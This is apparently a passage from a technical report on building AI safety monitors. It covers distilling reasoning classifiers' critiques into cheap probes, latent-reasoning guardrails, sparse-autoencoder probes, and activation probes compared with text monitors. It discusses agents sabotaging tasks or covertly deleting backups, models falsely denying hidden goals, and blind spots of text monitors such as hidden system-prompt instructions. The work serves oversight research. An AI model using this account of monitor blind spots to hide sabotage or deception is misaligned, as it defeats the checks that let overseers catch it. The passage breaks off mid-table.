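Suppose a critique r ends in a score s. A team can train a small language model to reproduce both, token by token, with the loss

L = −Σₜ ln p(rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) − ln p(s | x, r)

Alternatively, it can discard the text and use the score s as the soft label in the ordinary loss. A linear probe can't generate text, so it can learn only from the score.

Most of the imitation loss comes from the wording of the reasoning. GuardReasoner, a family of safety classifiers that write out their reasoning, produces about 270 tokens of reasoning per case. If every token counts equally, a one-token verdict makes up about 0.4% of the terms in the loss.

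Imitation can also make the score erratic. In the cleanup example, 30% of the sessions that the monitor cannot distinguish deleted the backups. A teacher given the outcomes will write an incriminating critique for each of those and an innocent explanation for the rest. A student that imitates this perfectly will write incriminating critiques for a random 30% of the sessions, scoring them near 1 and the others near 0. A score-only student would give every session 0.3.

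This matters when false alarms must be rare. If the student writes an incriminating critique for 2% of harmless transcripts, and all of these critiques end in the top score, then any threshold that flags anything has a false positive rate of at least 2%, or about 20,000 false alarms a day in the running example. Averaging the scores of several critiques can restore a graded score, but it takes several times the compute. A team could do the averaging once, during development, and train a score-only student on the results.

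### What the writing costs

*RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed safety classifiers of about 8 billion parameters on three tasks: detecting harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals. Accuracy is the mean F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases caught.

| Monitor | What it does before the verdict | Mean F1 | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
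| GuardReasoner-8B | Writes its reasoning | 83.95 | 792 ms |
| ThinkGuard-8B | Nothing (can explain afterwards) | 78.55 | 38 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Nothing | 84.50 | 64 ms |
| RealGuard-8B | Reasons in hidden states | 84.91 | 57 ms |

At these speeds, processing a million cases a day would require about nine copies of GuardReasoner running continuously, while one copy of any of the other three could do it with capacity left over. Transcripts from a coding agent are much longer than these chat exchanges, so all four would take longer per case.

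RealGuard runs faster by compressing its reasoning. It starts as a model that writes out its reasoning, and training then replaces the text, one task at a time, with hidden states, which are internal vectors that the model feeds back as input instead of words. The loss covers only the remaining text and the final labels, so the hidden states have to supply whatever the missing text contributed. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) replaced the reasoning with six hidden-state steps. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 84.23 on five sets of harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 84.40 for GuardReasoner. Across all their tests, it ran 12.9 times as fast as GuardReasoner.

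*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) applies this idea to critiques that argue for both the safe and the unsafe reading of a prompt. Its student learns separate hidden states for each reading, matching those of a teacher that writes both out. The loss also includes the true labels, so the student isn't limited to copying the teacher's verdicts. All these monitors are still language models that need their own compute to run, and a probe on activations the agent already computes needs far less.

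### How deliberative monitors learn

The deliberative monitors of 2026 apply critique training to AI agents. They are open-weight language models that look for scheming, which their developers define as pursuing an unauthorized goal while hiding it from overseers. Training has six steps:

1. **Collect labelled transcripts.** The developers combined two synthetic sets of scheming agents with public data on covert sabotage in code and in shell commands, up to 8,688 transcripts in all.
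2. **Write critiques.** Gemini 2.5 Pro reads each transcript along with a long specification of what counts as scheming. It lists specific actions and inconsistencies, gives the strongest innocent explanation, says what unauthorized goal the actions could serve, weighs the two readings and assigns a score. The scale runs from ordinary work, through open sabotage, to sustained deception.
3. **Use the label.** If the score contradicts the true label, Gemini writes a new critique with guidance based on that label.
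4. **Filter.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the critiques on whether they cite real evidence, consider both sides, follow the scoring scale and are consistent. The developers keep the best critique of each transcript, provided it passes a quality threshold.
5. **Imitate.** The student learns to reproduce the critique and score. It sees a short prompt and the agent's actions, but not the specification or the agent's private reasoning.
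6. **Reinforce.** In an optional last stage, the student writes its own critiques. It earns rewards for readable, well-calibrated scores that rank bad transcripts above harmless ones.

The privileged information here is the specification and the label. The specification is privileged only because processing it every time takes a lot of compute, and a team could put it back into the prompt if the student needed it.

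Imitation produced most of the improvement in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, the two models whose training stages the developers compared. Reinforcement learning added a smaller gain, and the developers stopped it when the returns diminished and the models began to overfit. Performance improved as the training set grew from 204 to 8,688 transcripts, but the gains became smaller. When the developers added sabotage data to an initial set of 1,350 synthetic transcripts of software engineering in companies, the data that differed most from that set produced the largest improvements, though not every addition helped.

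The evaluation used six datasets from outside the training mix, including sabotage of machine learning research, attacks on infrastructure code and misuse of office tools. The best of the trained monitors, Qwen3.5-27B, outscored prompted versions of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 and cost less per transcript. It also outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the critiques it was trained on. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher still but cost considerably more.

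The student can beat its teacher because it was trained on critiques that had been corrected using the label and filtered by a second model, whereas the prompted Gemini had neither kind of help. The result doesn't show how much the text of the critiques contributed, which would require a comparison with the same student trained on the same labels alone. The main score is also lenient for a monitor that has to read everything. It covers false positive rates up to 20%, or about 200,000 false alarms a day in the running example.

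Running a 27-billion-parameter model on every transcript is too expensive for most services. The coding company could instead use the model as a teacher, scoring the 100,000 unreviewed transcripts with it and training the probe on those scores.

### Do critiques beat plain verdicts?

The clearest evidence that training on critiques can help a model that writes nothing when deployed comes from ordinary language tasks. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model with two outputs. One is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at the last token of the input. The other learns to continue the text with a rationale from Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed by the correct answer. The team trains on the sum of the two losses, then removes the second output. The finished classifier takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one and handles 96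 to 142 times as many cases per second as the same models when they write their reasoning.

On seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, this raised the average score of four models by 0.65% to 5.47% relative to training on labels alone. Llama-3.2-3B gained the most, rising from 77.3 to 81.6. More than half of its gain came from one task, choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event, where the score rose from 72.2 to 89.2. But a version that kept the second loss and left out the rationales scored 91.4 on that task, so the rationales don't explain the gain there. Over all seven tasks, leaving out the rationales lowered the average to 78.4, and pairing each input with the rationale for a different input lowered it to 65.1. Each figure comes from a single training run.

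The rationale has to stay out of the classifier's input. *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a toxic-message detector that is trained with the teacher's rationale appended to each message but used without it, a mismatch the paper acknowledges. The student can learn to read the verdict from the rationale, which it won't have in use. In the design of Xu and colleagues, the classifier can't do this because it reads a state that the model computes before the rationale begins.

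For safety classifiers, the advantage of critiques is smaller and less consistent. Liu and colleagues continued training three sizes of GuardReasoner in different ways, with these mean F1 scores:

| Further training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67 | 82.52 | 83.95 |
| Verdicts only | 81.50 | 82.98 | 82.95 |
| Written reasoning | 82.04 | 82.78 | 83.61 |
| Reasoning replaced by hidden states | 82.69 | 84.41 | 85.02 |

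Training on written reasoning beat training on verdicts by about half a point at two sizes and did slightly worse at the third. Training on hidden states did best at all three sizes. However, every model in the table had learned from written reasoning before the comparison began, so even the students trained only on verdicts had benefited from it.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) removes this confusion by starting from the same untrained base model each time. Training it to give the verdict directly worked as well as GuardReasoner's method. When the reasoning classifier generated its reasoning again, the verdict almost never changed, which suggests that the verdict was fixed before the reasoning began. If so, averaging several critiques from such a student wouldn't produce a graded score either. At a strict false positive rate, a small encoder trained only on labels also caught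 far more harmful cases than the reasoning classifier, because the reasoning classifier's confidence clustered at the extremes.

*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found the same pattern when it compared models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning generally raised AUROC, but at false positive rates below 1% the models did better without it. In one example, a model became steadily more confident that a harmless request was unsafe as it reasoned. A monitor that reads all traffic has to operate in that range of false positive rates, so these results favor a student that outputs only a score, even if its teacher reasons at length.

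### Reasoning classifiers as labellers

Several companies already run classifiers that reason, and these could label training data for smaller ones. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that read a written policy and decide whether a piece of content violates it. They are a public version of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

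OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests models on several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if every decision is right. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b 46.3% and GPT-5 with reasoning 43.2%. But according to the report, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

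In production, OpenAI's small classifiers first pick out content relevant to topics such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. OpenAI doesn't describe using its reasoning models to label data for the small classifiers, but a reasoning classifier could clearly be useful for this during development. When a policy changes, a team can use one to relabel its stored examples under the new wording and then retrain its probe, without paying experts to read everything again. OpenAI recommends its reasoning models when a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier and cares more about label quality than speed. In offline labelling, quality usually does matter more than speed.

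The labeller needs testing before it labels training data. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) used a larger safety model to label the training data for classifiers small enough to run without a graphics processor. It compared candidate labellers on correctly labelled examples and chose Llama Guard 3 8B, which gives verdicts without reasoning. Even the chosen model scored an average F1 of only 0.517 across harm categories and wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless cases. On the coding company's traffic, a labeller with that false positive rate would produce at least 68 false positives for every real case of sabotage.

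### Testing a teacher that knows the answer

In the third step of the deliberative recipe, the teacher receives the true label and then writes an argument for it. This keeps difficult cases in the training set. If the company's teacher missed 30% of the 350 bad transcripts among its 3,500 reviewed ones, discarding every critique with the wrong score would remove 105 bad transcripts, probably the ones the monitor could learn most from. But a teacher that is given the label may write an argument that would not have led it to that label on its own.

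Research on mathematics has examined this kind of teacher more closely through on-policy self-distillation, in which a copy of the student that has the worked solution scores the student's attempts token by token. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, divided the path from solution to student into four stages and tested each one on Qwen3 models of three sizes:

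- **Source:** can the teacher use the solution?
- **Encoding:** do its token scores become more useful as a result?
- **Transmission:** does the student learn from those scores?
- **Expression:** does the student apply what it learned when it works alone?

The source stage used problems that a model had failed in all 12 attempts. It also used other attempts, cut off just after the first mistake, to see whether the teacher could recover.

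| Task for the teacher | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems solved without the solution | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Hard problems solved with the solution | 40.5% | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| Recovery from a mistake without the solution | 48.5% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Recovery from a mistake with the solution | 74.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

The teacher clearly made use of the solution, though in a third of the improved answers to hard problems it copied the solution closely. It was much worse at judging someone else's work. The researchers showed it 200 pairs of partial solutions at each size, one sound and one containing an error. With the solution in hand, the teacher flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty ones. At 4B and 8B it flagged more without the solution. It judged both members of a pair correctly at most 13% of the time, while tossing a coin would manage 25%. (Some responses were unreadable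 and counted as wrong, which lowers the figures.)

Giving the teacher the solution always changed the token scores, but rarely in a useful direction. If the scores tracked correctness, the teacher should disagree more with wrong attempts than with right ones. Using its disagreement to tell them apart gave an AUROC near 0.5, which is chance level, in most settings. When the researchers used the scores to choose among four ways of continuing an attempt, the success rate rose reliably only for the smallest model, from 57.4% to 63.1%.

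At the transmission stage, some students improved, but not because their teachers had seen the solution. The largest sustained gains came when the teacher used reasoning mode and the student answered directly. At step 20, students whose teachers had seen the solution were slightly ahead. By step 100, they trailed students whose teachers had not seen it by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 percentage points at the three sizes, though the first difference could be due to chance. Qiu and Agarwal suggest that some of the gains came from making the model's reasoning-mode behavior easier to elicit when it answers directly, but they consider the mechanism unresolved.

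In the last stage, students trained on verified corrections of specific mistakes became better at predicting corrections they hadn't seen, but no better at recovering from a mistake on their own. This was a small pilot with 20 to 25 test questions per model, most of which the models could already solve.

One method in the audit, Purified OPSD, did pass on something from the solution. It reduces the part of the teacher's signal that depends only on having the solution. With teacher and student both in reasoning mode, it finished 0.7 to 1.9 points above the starting model, while the standard method finished 1.9 to 3.6 points below. The gain must have come from the solution, because in this setting a teacher without the solution would be identical to the student and teach it nothing.

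### Where the other studies agree and disagree

In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem. Its students had the highest accuracy in eight of nine comparisons. With Qwen3-8B, they beat the students of teachers given the solution to the same problem by 9 to 11 points. A difference in reasoning mode can't explain this improvement, because both teacher and student answered directly in that experiment. The researchers suggest that having any worked solution changes how the teacher scores an attempt. Examples from physics made the students much worse, so the topic still mattered.

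The same paper reports that training a 4B student with a teacher that had no extra material cut the student's accuracy on one competition from 23.2% to 1.2%. In principle, such a teacher should leave the student unchanged, because the two are the same model with the same information. The collapse probably reflects a technical difference in how the teacher and student were given the problem.

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard method with both models answering directly and found no average gain across the three Qwen3 sizes. Qiu and Agarwal also found no lasting gain when the modes matched. These results conflict with those of Ichihara and colleagues, whose 8B student gained 4 to 17 points from the standard method. The groups used the same family of models and similar training problems, so the outcome seems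 to depend heavily on training details.

Li and colleagues found some benefit from giving the teacher the correct solution. When the loss was computed on the first 256 tokens of each attempt, students gained an average of 0.9 points across five models if the teacher had the correct solution and lost 0.7 if it had an unrelated one. With 1,024 tokens, they lost 1.0 points in both cases. Students did about as well when the teacher had wrong final answers as when it had right ones. On Qwen3-1.7B, they reached 39.9% with correct answers and 40.8% to 42.2% with false ones.

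Zhang and colleagues, whose polished solutions added 1.3 points, also found that teachers with the same solutions produced gains when the student answered directly during training and losses when it wrote long reasoning. Test conditions could also reverse the ranking. Complete reasoning traces raised SmolLM3's score by 2.0 points when it reasoned before answering at test time, but lowered it by 10.6 points when it answered directly.

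A teacher may do better with less information. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced full solutions averaging 657 tokens with hints of 18 to 39 tokens, such as the type of problem or the name of a useful method. The best kind of hint beat the full solution by 1.4 points at 4B and 1.6 at 8B, but the full solution did better at 1.7B. These figures are inflated because they use each student's best checkpoint on the test problems. When the researchers repeated the training and chose checkpoints in other ways, two of the three kinds of hint still did better than the full solution on average at the larger sizes. *One Symptom, Three Levers* cites relative losses of up to 17% when models that reason before answering learn from teachers with privileged information.

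### From mathematics to monitors

All these experiments train a model to solve problems, whereas a monitor has to judge someone else's work. The most relevant result is therefore the teacher's failure to recognize errors. A teacher that knows a transcript contains sabotage will give the right score every time, so the team can't use the score to judge the critique and has to check whether the critique identifies the right evidence. When testers planted the sabotage, the team knows which command was harmful and can count how often the critiques cite it, with and without the label in the teacher's prompt.

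This check matters most when the label rests on evidence outside the transcript. If the missing backups showed up only in a sandbox rerun, a teacher that has to justify a guilty verdict from the transcript alone will cite something harmless, and the student will learn to treat it as a sign of guilt. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* warns of a similar danger when the privileged information is an interpretation of the user's intent. A wrong interpretation can systematically shift what the student considers safe, which is worse than random label noise. The filtering step in the deliberative recipe should catch some invented evidence. Where it might miss some, training on the label without the critique is safer.

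Other parts of the mathematics results may not apply to monitors. A deliberative monitor's teacher is a separate, stronger model, and the student copies the teacher's finished critiques instead of having its own attempts scored. The teacher also sees only the label, which is closer to a final answer than to a worked solution. Nobody has yet repeated the four-stage audit on a monitor, or shown whether critiques written with access to the label train a better monitor than critiques written without it.

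The comparison would be cheap to run alongside the other controls, and its result would affect what a team should pay for. A critique that depends on the label requires an expert's verdict first, so the coding company could collect at most 5,000. If critiques written without the label work equally well for training, a reasoning model could produce them for the 100,000 unreviewed transcripts, and the company could keep its expert reviews for tuning and testing.

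## Signals from inside the monitored model

The coding company runs its own agent, so the activations that the agent computes anyway are part of the deployment input x, and the company's probe can read them. *AERIC* (2026) uses the term "same-pass" for monitors like this, which use only quantities already available while the model writes and never call a second model. A customer that uses the same agent through an interface gets only text. If that customer wants its own monitor, it can use activations only as privileged information, and only if the provider supplies them for a training sample.

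The customer could instead run the text through an open model and read that model's internals. *Sightline* (2026) does this by feeding a closed model's recorded prompt and output to an open "surrogate" and reading the surrogate's attention. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) proposes measuring how well such readings predict the closed model's behavior. Getting activations this way requires a full pass through a second model, whereas reading the monitored model's own activations takes almost no extra compute. The surrogate also processes only what the customer recorded, so its activations can't reveal a hidden instruction that the agent followed but that is missing from the record.

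### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in a model's activations usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes activations hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses them as a much longer list of features, nearly all zero at any moment. Ideally each feature stands for one recognizable thing, such as text about deleting files. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form, in which an encoder computes the features h from the activations a, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from h:

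h = σ(W₁a + b₁)  and  â = W₂h + b₂

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, often one that sets negative values to zero. Training minimizes ‖a − â‖² + β · Σ|hⱼ|. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most features to zero.

The encoder can take a lot of computation to run. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) used an autoencoder with 512,000 features, 64 of them active per token, trained on 136 billion tokens. For activations of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while an encoder of that size needs about 2 billion, roughly a quarter of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs to process the token.

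A deployed monitor doesn't have to compute every feature. The OpenAI researchers kept the 1,000 that differed most between the two classes. They also replaced the rule that selects the 64 largest features with a fixed threshold, so the monitor can compute each feature separately. Computing 1,000 features takes about 4 million multiplications per token, which is 1,000 times as many as a linear probe needs but only 0.05% of the model's own computation. Most of the remaining computation goes into training the autoencoder.

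### Plain probes, prompted probes and sparse features

Tillman and Mossing compared three ways of reading activations from a version of GPT-4o:

- A **plain probe** reads the activations at the last token of a passage.
- A **prompted probe** does the same after the researchers add a question, such as whether the passage contains violence. The model is then about to answer, so its last activations should concentrate on what the monitor needs.
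- A **sparse-feature probe** takes the highest value each feature reaches anywhere in the passage and fits a linear classifier to the 1,000 selected features.

The tasks were detecting harassment and violence in expert-labelled passages, telling right answers to difficult factual questions from wrong ones, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The largest training sets had about 600 positive examples for harassment, 900 for violence and 4,000 for the factual questions.

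| Situation | What worked best |
|---|---|
| No labels | Asking the model for a yes or no |
| Few labels | Prompted probe |
| Largest training sets, with compute to spare in use | Prompted or sparse-feature probe, about equal |
| Largest training sets, with little compute to spare in use | Sparse-feature probe, ahead of the plain probe |

With enough examples, all three beat asking the model directly, by a wide margin on the factual questions. The film reviews were an exception to the pattern, with sparse features doing worse than a plain probe when there were few labels. This is probably because the last token already summarizes the sentiment and the other tokens mostly add noise. Combining prompts with sparse features did not help substantially.

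Sparse features were less reliable on unfamiliar data. In four tests that changed the language or format of the passages, sparse features generalized worse than plain probes in two, while prompted probes matched or beat plain probes in all four. Tillman and Mossing did not run a fine-tuned text classifier on the same data, but they mention that a much smaller moderation model, trained on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best results.

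Prompted probing normally means rereading the whole conversation with a question attached, which takes too much compute to do for all traffic. The agent probes in *Telling FIBS* use a variant that needs less. After each tool call, the researchers append a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" to the agent's own conversation. They fill in "Yes" and then "No" as the answer and use the difference between the probe's two scores. If the service keeps the model's cached state, the model processes only a few extra tokens per step.

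### Probes against text monitors

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares probes with fine-tuned text monitors on the same responses from Qwen2.5-32B, labelled harmful or safe. One text monitor is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same source of data as the probes. The other is Qwen3Guard, a 4-billion-parameter safety classifier used as released. The mean probe averages over the whole response, and the rolling probe averages over a moving window.

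| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful caught, full response | Safe flagged, full response | Harmful caught while writing | Safe flagged while writing | Typical first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29% through |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14% through |
| Fine-tuned 7B model | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% | 57.5% | 16.3% | 16% through |
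| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% | 94.8% | 5.8% | 3% through |

The full-response thresholds were supposed to flag 1% of safe responses. The rolling probe caught as many harmful responses as the fine-tuned model but flagged 34 times as many safe ones. At those rates, the coding company would get about 68,000 false alarms a day from the probe and 2,000 from the fine-tuned model. The probes compare better while the response is still being written. Qwen3Guard raised the earliest alarms and caught the most harmful responses, but the rolling probe came within 3.5 points of its catch rate with less than a third of the false alarms.

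Qwen3Guard also needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation as the rolling probe. The probe has this advantage only when it is attached to the model that writes the response. Guan and colleagues also replayed a 14-billion-parameter model's responses through the 32-billion-parameter one so that the probe could score them. Blocking flagged responses cut the attack success rate from 50% to 4.2% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 10.8% to 12.4%, but each response then needed an extra pass through a larger model.

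*Telling FIBS* found that probes outperformed text monitors in SHADE-Arena, a test environment that gives an agent an ordinary task and sometimes a hidden instruction to carry out a harmful side task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. The gap was much wider at a 1% false positive rate. On the agent built from Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. The probes' performance was still improving at 153,000 training examples, far more than a linear probe needs on an easier task.

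The two comparisons differ in what the text monitors were given. Guan and colleagues gave their monitors the full prompt and response, and a harmful response is usually recognizable from its text. The text monitors in *Telling FIBS* received the agent's actions but not its private reasoning or its system prompt, which contained the hidden instruction.

### When activations add evidence

A model computes its activations from its weights and the tokens it has processed so far. The only random step is picking the next token, which then appears in the transcript. Anyone with the weights and the complete text could therefore recompute every activation exactly. For a single model with fixed weights, the activations contain no evidence about sabotage beyond what is in the complete text.

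Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, put a bound on the difference between two ideal monitors. One reads the prompt and the model's written reasoning, and the other reads the activations as well:

0 ≤ accuracy with activations − accuracy without ≤ √(2 · I(y; activations | prompt, reasoning))

The term I is mutual information, the average amount by which the activations reduce uncertainty about y once the text is known. If the activations come from the same tokens that the text monitor reads, both I and the gap are zero.

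For rare events, the bound is useful mainly in this zero case. If one transcript in 1,000 is bad, the total uncertainty about y is 0.0079 in natural-logarithm units. Activations that revealed every label would give a bound of 12.6 percentage points, but the true gain could be at most 0.1 points, because a monitor that calls everything harmless is already 99.9% accurate.

Real monitors are imperfect, so a probe can beat a text monitor even when the text monitor has the complete transcript. Anwar and colleagues divide the errors of a monitor that reads reasoning into two parts. The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts what the agent will do after that reasoning, and the elicitation error measures how badly it judges the resulting output. They expect elicitation error to be the larger part for current models. A probe may have an advantage because the agent has already done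 the hard part of interpreting the text.

Comparisons with text-only controls help check claims that a model's internals provided information beyond the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined methods that describe activations in words. On its feature-extraction tests, a model that read only the original text did as well as these methods or better. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related measure, the "black-to-white boost", which is how much a text monitor improves when it also receives probe scores.

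A probe on the agent's activations may help when a monitor can't see part of the text. Suppose an agent deletes old backups in two sessions with the same visible transcript. In one, a system prompt from the customer's administrator asked for the deletion. In the other, the system prompt told the agent to destroy the backups and say nothing. A monitor that sees only the transcript must give both sessions the same score. A probe may be able to tell them apart, because the agent's activations also depend on the system prompt.

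This missing evidence probably explains part of the probes' lead in *Telling FIBS*. It can't explain all of it, because the harmless examples included earlier steps from the same sabotage sessions, where the hidden instruction was already present. A probe that detected only the instruction would have flagged those steps too.

The text may also not show what a model was trained to do. In another experiment, *Telling FIBS* tested two fine-tuned models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. The denial was true for one and false for the other, and a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight such models, the probe scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five but only 0.63 on the weakest. A simpler method, comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying the goal, did about as well, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

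Written reasoning helps a text monitor only when it contains signs of the behavior. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained monitors to detect whether a hint from the user had changed a model's answer. In mathematics, a text monitor that read the reasoning and answer scored 0.92 and an activation probe scored 0.91. On common-sense questions, the text monitor scored 0.68 and the probe scored 0.81.

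The difference came largely from visible contradictions between the reasoning and the answer. In mathematics, the final answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of cases where the hint had changed the answer and in 4% of other cases. For the common-sense questions, a comparable mismatch occurred in 26% and 7% of cases, respectively. When the researchers created more mismatches by swapping in reasoning from unrelated questions, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82. The experiments used a single 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to rely on hints, so the gaps may differ in size for large agents.

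### Guard verdicts distilled into portable probes

Most distillation involving a model's internals uses labels derived from text to train probes on the model's activations. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) trains probes on automatically produced hallucination labels. Safety researchers can likewise train probes on verdicts from a guard model, a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe.

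A drawback is that each probe belongs to one model. Even when two models have activations of the same length, the individual numbers mean different things. In October 2026, Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, described a way around this:

1. Choose a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, and run them through every model. The safety experiments used 600.
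2. For each case, join the activations from all layers into one long vector.
3. Measure the angle between that vector and the vector for each anchor.
4. Train the probe on the list of 600 angles.

The list has the same length and order for every model, and a new model only has to process the anchors once, without labels. The method works if cases that are close together in one model are also close together in another.

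In the safety experiments, six models answered prompts from two public collections, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. Llama Guard 3 8B labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the researchers trained probes to predict those labels. The table gives the probes' AUROC. For the transferred probes, the researchers chose the source model without using labels from the target model.

| Probe and target | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
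|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, same model | 0.965 | 0.886 |
| Angle probe, same model | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Angle probe moved to another of the six models | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| Moved to OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Moved to Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| Moved to GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

Ordinary probes performed at chance when moved between two models with activations of the same length, so the angles made transfer possible. But transfer lowered the angle-based probes' recall at a 10% false positive rate more than their AUROC, and results on new model families ranged from good to almost useless. The BeaverTails figures for the last three models are imprecise because only 1.0% to 4.8% of those models' answers were unsafe. When the prompts changed along with the model, AUROC fell to 0.651 for transfer from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat and to 0.796 for transfer in the other direction.

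These scores all measure agreement with Llama Guard, which also supplied the training labels, so a probe scores higher if it copies Llama Guard's mistakes. Before relying on a portable probe, a team would need a few hundred independently labelled cases from the new model, which it could also use to train an ordinary probe for comparison.

### Using internals to teach a text monitor

A customer who can't access activations needs distillation in the opposite direction, from the monitored model's internals to a monitor that reads only text. No published experiment appears to have done this for a safety monitor, with either sparse features or probe scores as the teacher's input.

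The closest test used multiple-choice questions. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (Brown and Russell, 2026) trained a probe on activations from all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B to predict the right answer. It then used the probe's soft labels to train DeBERTa, a text classifier with 86 million parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column is calculated from the other three.

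| Questions | Baseline trained on labels | Probe teacher | Text student | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA-RAT) | 29.3 | 50.3 | 29.4 | 0% |
| Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) | 52.3 | 91.2 | 50.1 | −6% |
| Easier school science (ARC-Easy) | 73.5 | 97.2 | 75.1 | 7% |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU) | 31.8 | 73.5 | 30.7 | −3% |

The student beat one trained on Qwen's own answer probabilities by an average of 2.2 points, the comparison Brown and Russell emphasize. But it was 0.4 points worse on average than the baseline trained on ordinary labels, even though the teacher was far more accurate than either.

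The student was probably too weak. On the algebra questions, guessing among five options gives 20% accuracy, and a small classifier can't learn to solve algebra from better-calibrated answers. The soft labels may also have contained little information beyond the hard ones, because the 53-million-parameter probe trained on at most about 2,000 examples per benchmark, then scored those same examples without cross-fitting. Every example already had a label, so the teacher had no extra data to label.

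The coding company could run a better test. Suppose it wants to give customers a small text monitor for their own stored transcripts. The company has activations for its 3,500 reviewed transcripts and the 100,000 unreviewed ones.

1. **Fit three teachers on the 3,500 expert verdicts.** One reads activations, one reads 1,000 sparse features, and one is a large language model that reads the same text as the student.
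2. **Score the transcripts.** Each teacher scores the 100,000 unreviewed transcripts, and the team uses cross-fitting for the reviewed ones.
3. **Train four identical text monitors.** Three learn from the verdicts plus one teacher's scores, and the fourth learns from the verdicts alone.
4. **Repeat with less text.** The first round includes the system prompt and the agent's reasoning in the stored transcripts. The second leaves both out for the students and the text teacher, but the activations still come from the original sessions.

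If all three taught students beat the fourth by the same amount, the benefit comes from labelling more transcripts, and the company doesn't need the model's internals. If the students of the activation teachers do better in the first round, those teachers made better use of evidence available to all the monitors. A lead that appears only in the second round would mean that hidden evidence improved the labels enough to help a student that never sees it. That lead may be small even if the activation teachers are excellent, because the student can learn only the part of the teachers' scores that the visible text predicts.

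The sparse-feature teacher may have an advantage over the plain probe because it is much easier to inspect. Before it labels anything, a reviewer can look at the features it relies on most and remove any that respond to the testers' style of planting sabotage.

The company's 1,000 test transcripts would include only about 100 bad ones. If a monitor catches half of them, the standard error of its catch rate is 5 percentage points, which could easily hide a real difference between students. Reducing the standard error to about 2 points would take 600 bad transcripts, so the company would have to plant several hundred more cases of sabotage, using methods that do not appear in the training data.

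## Testing whether the extra signal made the difference

Provodin and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a good privileged teacher can fail to improve its student. The table gives their results on four real datasets, using a rescaled AUROC in the first two rows and percent accuracy in the other two.

| Dataset | Privileged information | Baseline | Student | Teacher | Gap recovered | 95% range |
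|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
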